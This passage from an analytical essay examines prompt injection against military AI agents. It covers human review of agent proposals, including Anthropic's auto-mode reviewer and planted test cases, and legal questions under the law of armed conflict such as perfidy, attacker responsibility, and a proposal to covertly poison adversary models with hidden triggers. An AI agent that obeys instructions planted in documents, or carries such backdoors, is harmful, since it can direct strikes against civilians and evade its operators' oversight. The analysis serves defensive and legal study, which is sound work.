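An army can save time by matching the amount of review to how easily people can undo an action. Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, because the user can reverse the edits, and reserves its checks for riskier actions. A unit could let an agent summarise papers without approval, notify the officer of flights she can recall, and hold every strike until she has checked it. If nine in ten of her 24 proposals an hour were recallable, she would have 25 minutes for each of the rest. The danger is misclassifying an action. For example, an officer can recall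 a drone, but if its route has already revealed a missile battery's position, the enemy keeps that information.

Adding a second officer with separate sources would catch more injected proposals. If each officer independently stops 90% of them and either can refuse a proposal, 1% get through. The two officers would also stop nearly 4% of genuine proposals, so only about one refusal in 41 would be correct. Two three-minute reviews take six minutes of staff time, although the officers can work in parallel.

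Checking the original document takes the officer perhaps a minute or two per proposal, and much longer if she has to wait for a linguist. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should fetch the page that the grid reference came from, since a hijacked agent could choose a more convincing page. The officer would then see any injected instruction that was visible on the page, but a forged diary would look as genuine to her as it did to the agent.

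It may also help to hide the agent's explanation at first. In Anthropic's auto mode, the model that reviews actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the material it has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and found that adding them made the reviewer worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. An officer could study the map and the original page before she reads the summary, which would take no extra time. But a reviewer who saw only her request and the proposed flight would probably approve the trip to the valley, because she had asked for a look at anything urgent.

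Planted test cases, like the one in Anthropic's study, would keep officers alert and measure how alert they are. Suppose the unit adds ten harmless fakes to every 1,000 proposals. If the officer catches them at the same 90% rate, about a third of her refusals will be correct instead of 4%, which gives her more reason to stay suspicious. Reviewing the fakes at three minutes each would add half an hour per 1,000 proposals. The software has to cancel every fake even if she approves it, and she must not start to assume that anything strange is a test.

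Training takes time before a campaign rather than during one. Defense One reports that Chinese military writers want commanders to practise overruling their own machines. *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on the technology, and recommended simulations and war games that include deception and bad advice from AI. Instructors would watch for officers who override an algorithm when it is wrong and have them explain why. Defense One's report gives no results from this training.

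The evidence from West Point is suggestive at best. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues couldn't show that the cadets' training was the reason. In their statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict these errors. American training also lags behind use of the software. In May, Stanley counted more than 30,000 people trained on GenAI.mil among over 1.2 million users, or about one in 40.

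### Whether imperfect confirmation is enough

People who favor human confirmation can accept all these weaknesses and still want a person to decide. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Even a reviewer who misses many injected proposals may make an attack less attractive, because refusing just one can expose the attack.

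Suppose an enemy puts the same line in many documents and it produces ten proposals. Even if the officer is no more alert than Anthropic's testers, and her chance of noticing is independent each time, the chance that she stops at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.136)^10 ≈ 77%

If she then finds the planted line, the unit can search for other copies and recheck what it has already approved. But at that rate, an average of about six injected proposals would take effect before the first refusal. That may be acceptable for drone flights, since the unit loses some hours and learns what the enemy is trying to do. For artillery, it would mean about six strikes on places the enemy chose. Confirmation by a tired reviewer can therefore limit the damage from actions that can be recalled, but strikes need a reviewer who catches nearly everything. That reviewer would need fewer proposals to check and separate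 evidence to check them against.

Operator review offers the least protection in air defence, where a crew may have about a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did before it shot down a British Tornado. A person's decision can also make the result worse. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

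An air-defence crew with a minute to act can't open a captured document and check it. People have to exercise most of their judgment in advance, when they decide what the system may fire at and which information it may use. An agent that reads captured documents should therefore have no way to change how the system classifies an aircraft.

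## What the law of armed conflict says about deceiving enemy AI

An enemy who plants text for a military AI agent to read is usually acting lawfully. The law of armed conflict has long allowed armies to deceive each other, and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, expressly permits ruses of war. The article's examples, quoted in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025), are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The false papers at Beersheba and the decoy guns at Zhurihe would both qualify as ruses, whether they fooled people or software. The law restricts only some deception, mainly the kinds that abuse its protections or endanger civilians.

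Russia and China have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not, and Iran signed it without ratifying it. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, still applies to all of them. It includes most of the limits described here, though states disagree about the details.

### Perfidy and the other limits

Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust in the law's protection. A soldier commits it if he pretends to surrender and then opens fire, or if he poses as a civilian or a wounded man for the same purpose. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15*, a worked case on the website of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists four conditions for perfidy. The deception must concern a protection under the law of armed conflict, and it must invite the enemy's confidence in that protection. The deceiver must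 intentionally betray that confidence, and the enemy must be killed, injured or captured as a result. The United States holds that the customary ban doesn't cover capture, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does. Destroying equipment by the same trick isn't perfidy under either view.

These conditions exclude most false orders, and most injected instructions are false orders. Akkuş argues that a faked video of a commander ordering his troops into a trap could be perfidy. The Cyber Law Toolkit considers a similar case, in which one state hacks its opponent's force-tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two armies, so that the opponent's pilots call off an air strike and its soldiers on the ground die. It concludes that this isn't perfidy, because the law of armed conflict doesn't protect an army from its own fire. A false order likewise exploits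 trust in the chain of command, not trust in the law, so the Toolkit's view seems better.

A separate rule forbids any improper use of the red cross, the white flag, the United Nations emblem and similar signs, even if nobody gets hurt. Lawyers are unsure how far it covers digital imitations. In another of the Toolkit's cases, a state hacks an ICRC phone app to announce that aid is available beside a bridge, and the crowd that gathers blocks the enemy's reinforcements. The message deceives civilians rather than the enemy, so it isn't perfidy, but it probably still breaks the law because the Geneva Conventions protect the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem. Planted text that uses those words could break the same rule.

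Article 48 of the Protocol also requires each side to distinguish civilians from fighters and direct its operations only against military targets. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in every military operation, and Article 58 requires each side to do what is feasible to protect the civilians under its own control. These duties apply to an adversary who plants a text even if the planting isn't an attack. Kwik concludes that the adversary may not deceive a system when it will obviously go on a rampage in a crowded street as a result. But only an attacker has the duty of proportionality, which is to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

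### Who is the attacker when a deceived system kills

Suppose an adversary deceives an automated gun and it kills people in a market. Either side could be called the attacker, since the adversary caused the shots but the deployer's weapon fired them. The attacker must verify the target, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions. Kwik worries that neither side will do this if each can call the other the attacker.

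Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Most lawyers now also consider an act's effects, so a cyber operation counts as an attack if its author can expect it to kill people or damage objects, even though a line of text isn't violent in itself.

No treaty deals with a weapon that the enemy has partly taken over. Dinstein and Dahl (2020), in *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict*, present rules that a group of 15 experts adopted by consensus as a restatement of existing law. The manual binds nobody. Its Rule 45 makes a person who seizes control of a weapon responsible for its later use, in proportion to how much control he has and for how long. Partial control appears only in the commentary, for which a smaller drafting committee takes sole responsibility. By Kwik's account, the commentary distinguishes three situations:

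1. The adversary knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a type of target, that he has chosen. He is responsible for the strike.
2. He intends the weapon to hit civilians or others whom the law protects, or to strike indiscriminately. He is again responsible.
3. He can foresee that his interference will make the weapon indiscriminate, but he doesn't intend it. He may be in breach of his duties of care, but the deployer apparently remains the attacker.

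If the two sides are still fighting for control when the weapon strikes, it may be impossible to hold either responsible, according to the commentary. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, however, describes a case in which the defender can be partly responsible. A state tries to take over an incoming missile, the attacker resists, and the missile crashes into a neighbourhood in the defending state. The defender is partly responsible if it could predict that its interference would put its own people at greater risk.

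William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, proposes that a defender who turns violence away from its intended target, without using the weapon as his own, doesn't take on an attacker's duties. He calls this a parry. The British reports that led Germany to shorten the range of its V-1s seem to fit, because their purpose was to spare central London rather than to hit the suburbs.

Kwik's own test is based on what the adversary could foresee. If he knows or strongly expects that his deception will lead to death, injury or damage, he is the attacker, even if he doesn't care who or what gets hit. The table applies the test to the five aims an adversary might have.

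| What the adversary wants | Whether he is the attacker |
|---|---|
| Fire on the deployer's own forces | Yes, and he must weigh the risk to civilians |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and he may be guilty of a war crime |
| Fire wasted on anything else | Yes, if he can foresee the harm |
| Real targets missed | Usually not, unless serious harm to military operations counts as violence |
| More errors of any kind | Depends on how clearly he can foresee the results |

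This goes further than the Oslo Manual, which still treats the deployer as the attacker when the adversary foresees indiscriminate fire but doesn't intend it. Kwik shifts the duties because a deployer often can't detect an altered image before the system reacts to it. That reason is weaker for an injected instruction in ordinary type, which a person could find and read.

Boothby's test depends on what the adversary wanted, which is hard to prove. The Cyber Law Toolkit rejects motive as part of the definition of attack, partly because requiring it would give anyone who commits violence a convenient excuse. Kwik's test avoids that problem but is vague, because no rule sets how likely harm must be before it counts as foreseeable.

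### Where an injected instruction falls

The lawyers who devised these tests were thinking of hacked missiles and altered images. An adversary who uses a misleading pattern has little control over what the weapon does next, but one who injects an instruction can specify the place and time of an attack. If the agent has the authority to fire and obeys, the adversary has chosen the target, which is the Oslo Manual's first situation. Under Rule 45, the adversary would be responsible only while the agent was carrying out the instruction. Kwik considers hidden triggers in a poisoned model the kind of deception most likely to count as an attack, because the person who plants them decides when and how the system fails. An injected instruction can give an adversary similar control.

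The low success rate of many injections doesn't necessarily help the adversary legally. If he directly intends violence, even a failed attempt is an attack. If he is indifferent to whether violence results, the number of attempts matters, because an adversary who plants the same line on thousands of pages can hardly claim that an occasional success was unforeseeable.

The adversary's responsibility is less clear when the agent only advises and an operator decides. Kwik, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggests asking whether the operator acted reasonably in following the advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that she would follow it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a mistaken approval is foreseeable, so the operator's approval shouldn't automatically clear the adversary.

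Kwik also discusses the comparison of a tank crew that obeys a voice on the radio telling it to fire on its own side. Most people would blame the crew for its stupidity, not the enemy for failing to take precautions. An agent that obeys a sentence in a captured document behaves much like that crew, and the deployer is responsible for having chosen to field it.

The distinction between an injected instruction and false content matters a great deal to engineers but may matter less to lawyers. Like an injected instruction, a forged diary that describes a school as a headquarters names a target, and its author can foresee a strike, so he could also be an attacker under Kwik's test. A test based on control would more easily treat the two differently, because the forger leaves the decision to the deployer's staff and software, while the author of an injected instruction tries to take it from them.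 Traditionally, whoever fires is still the attacker when enemy misinformation causes an attack to go wrong.

An injected instruction helps prove the adversary's intent. Kwik concedes that courts can't observe intent directly, and suggests inferring it from the technical features of the deception. Little inference is needed when the injected text is an instruction to fire on a particular street. But the text doesn't show who wrote it, and the deployer, which holds the document and the logs, has an obvious interest in blaming the enemy.

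### Whether a machine has confidence to betray

In one Cyber Law Toolkit scenario, hackers kill an enemy commander through his insulin pump, using malware that identifies itself to the pump as a medical provider. The hackers abuse the protected status of medical providers, but they deceive only the pump. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, records a split among its experts over such cases. Some thought that gaining a computer system's confidence was enough for perfidy, while others thought that the confidence had to be a human being's.

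Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei take the first side in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian transponder codes and moves like a medical evacuation. This deceives the defender's AI rather than a soldier. The AI classifies the convoy as medical, so a second system holds its fire. Minutes later the convoy releases armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

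The objection is that Article 37 concerns leading an adversary "to believe" something, and software has no beliefs. It calculates the most likely label and takes the action programmed for that label. Kwik himself preferred this reading in his 2024 article, arguing that nobody can fool a machine because it only executes its program.

The 2026 article defines reliance by its function. If a system classifies a vehicle as protected and for that reason withholds an otherwise lawful attack, it has relied on the signal. The ban is meant to keep signs of protection trustworthy, so that armies can safely respect them. White, Kwik and Velenczei warn of a "compliance paradox" if the ban doesn't cover machines. The more faithfully an army builds its systems to spare ambulances, the easier those systems are to exploit, and the more reason the army has to make them ignore the red cross, which would endanger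 people in real ambulances.

The paradox is a good reason for states to want the rule, but it is weaker evidence that they have already accepted it. Courts also tend to interpret crimes narrowly, and the International Criminal Court's statute requires this. A commander can't yet be confident that a court would convict an enemy who deceived only software. The dispute doesn't arise if an officer sees the false label and holds her fire because of it, since the adversary has then deceived a person.

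The article deals only with deliberate deception. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* considers cyber-defence agents that learn by trial and error and might discover such a trick without anyone planning it.

Whether an injected instruction is a lawful deception may depend on its wording. Text that makes an agent leave a vehicle out of its report works like camouflage, whereas text that makes it record the vehicle as an ambulance exploits the enemy's respect for the law. Kwik notes that intent to abuse the law is harder to establish when someone uses an altered image, because he may not know which label saved his soldiers. Someone who wrote "ambulance" in an injected instruction would find it hard to claim he didn't know the label.

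Kwik is more doubtful that inventing civilians counts as using human shields. If planted text convinces an agent that dozens of families live beside an ammunition depot, the deployer may cancel a strike. His first instinct is that this isn't shielding, because the adversary has put no real civilians in danger, though he accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

### Poisoned models and public feeds

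Writing for the Lieber Institute, Major Conti proposes that the United States secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. The proposal relies largely on American law. Title 50 of the US Code allows covert action abroad if the president approves it in a formal finding and notifies Congress. Much of the poisoning would happen in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't apply, but Conti recommends following its principles as a matter of policy. Planners would corrupt a model that identifies military vehicles, for example, and leave alone any system that supports civilian infrastructure. Hidden triggers would activate only in clearly defined military situations. Conti accepts that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might try to blame the United States.

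Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than other methods to count as an attack, because the poisoner can seldom foresee when and where the system will be used. If an adversary makes a weapon more aggressive a month before its owner might deploy it, nobody can sensibly estimate the civilian harm. Conti's narrow triggers would reduce the danger to civilians, but they would also give the United States more control over the result. Under Kwik's test, that control makes the United States more likely to count as the attacker if the trigger works during a war. An attacker's extra duties shouldn't trouble a planner who already takes the care that Conti recommends.

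Text on a public website is much harder to direct at a particular target. An instruction meant for a military intelligence AI agent could just as easily reach one run by an aid agency, a newspaper or a neutral government. If its author can foresee deaths or damage and cannot limit them to military targets, planting it may be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 of the Protocol forbids. The law of neutrality also protects neutral territory from attack, though states disagree about how it applies to computer networks. If the text can only slow the agents down, its author must still take constant care to spare civilians.

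Someone writing an injected prompt could reduce the risk by addressing it only to agents that have a particular military tool, although aid agencies also fly drones, so their agents may have some of the same tools. Mantis avoids most of this risk because it targets only agents that have already broken into its decoys. Those decoys also resemble the fake networks in the first case of the Cyber Law Toolkit, which treats the use of those networks as a lawful ruse.

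American criminal law might not fill the gap when a civilian writes the injected prompt. The main US computer crime statute punishes people who enter systems without authorisation. In the student article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna argues that the statute fits prompt injection badly, because the person who plants the prompt writes only on his own page and the agent uses valid credentials for everything it does afterwards.

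### What the deployer still owes

The deployer keeps its legal duties even if the adversary counts as the attacker or has itself broken the law. Kwik compares this to the use of human shields, which doesn't entitle the other side to launch a disproportionate strike. The deployer must monitor its system, intervene if the system becomes a danger to civilians, and make it as resistant to deception as feasible. An army that releases a weapon whose AI has been badly poisoned could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

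Kwik limits this to interference that the deployer could foresee and identify. A force that trained its model on unchecked internet data is in a worse legal position than one that took reasonable precautions and still missed a well-hidden trigger. Claiming that prompt injection was unforeseeable is a poor defence, because Britain's NCSC and the AI companies have warned about it publicly. An army should therefore expect captured papers to contain instructions, even if it can't predict the wording.

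The law is unsettled on how much protection armies must provide. The Cyber Law Toolkit suggests that the duty to take feasible precautions in attack may include securing a missile's controls against hackers, but notes that no state has explicitly said so. If the suggestion is right, the same duty could require an army to keep untrusted text away from decisions to fire, provided its engineers have a workable way to do it.

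Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy. It is unclear whether an agent that only summarises documents needs a review. The case is stronger for one that nominates targets, because it is more likely to be a means of warfare. The Lieber Institute article raises the question of how such reviews should account for an enemy who manipulates what a system recognises. A review of one model may also be of little use in assessing its replacement, so an army that changes models every month would have to repeat at least part of the work.

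The adversary may also need to conduct a legal review. Akkuş argues that deepfakes are a means or method of warfare under Article 36, and the same argument would cover a programme for planting instructions in documents.

### Three cases

In the first case, a line in the captured papers makes the agent keep the unit's drone on the ground. This is an ordinary ruse because it doesn't invoke any legal protection. Whether it is also an attack depends partly on what counts as damage. The Cyber Law Toolkit reports that Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and several others also count disabling an object. A drone that stays in its case because nobody requested a flight has hardly been disabled, and the adversary could lawfully destroy it anyway.

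Small changes to the facts alter the legal answer. If the text brings down a drone over a town, the adversary can foresee a crash and has to consider the people below. If the text keeps the drone away by inventing a medical evacuation, and the adversary then ambushes the patrol the drone was meant to protect, he has exploited the unit's respect for the law. That could be perfidy if soldiers die as a result.

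In the second case, planted text makes the agent record a rocket launcher as an ambulance. If the officer sees the label and holds her fire, and the launcher then kills some of her soldiers, the adversary has committed perfidy on almost any reading. If an automated system held fire instead, with nobody watching, whether this is perfidy depends on whether a machine can have confidence to betray. If the launcher only escapes, the ban in Article 37 doesn't apply because nobody has died. Painting a red cross on the launcher would be unlawful in all three versions, but it is less certain that a false database entry would be. The lie doesn't give the launcher legal protection, so the unit may attack the launcher after learning the truth, but it must still respect real ambulances.

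In the third case, the text describes a crowded market as an assembly point for troops, and the deployer's artillery shells it. If the adversary wanted to kill civilians, he has attacked them in violation of Article 51 and is responsible according to both the Oslo Manual and Kwik. He is also responsible if he only wanted to divert the shells from his own troops, because he knowingly chose the target. The tests give different results if he asks only for fire to go elsewhere and the agent picks the market by itself. Boothby would probably call that a parry. Kwik would ask whether the adversary could foresee it, and in a densely populated town he probably could.

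If the market is in territory that the adversary controls, the Toolkit's reasoning implies that he hasn't launched an attack in the legal sense, because his act wasn't directed against his opponent. He would instead have violated the shoppers' right to life under human rights law. Wherever the market is, the deployer had to do everything feasible to verify the target before firing. If its staff relied on the agent's output without checking a map of the town, they failed in that duty, and both sides can be responsible for the same deaths.
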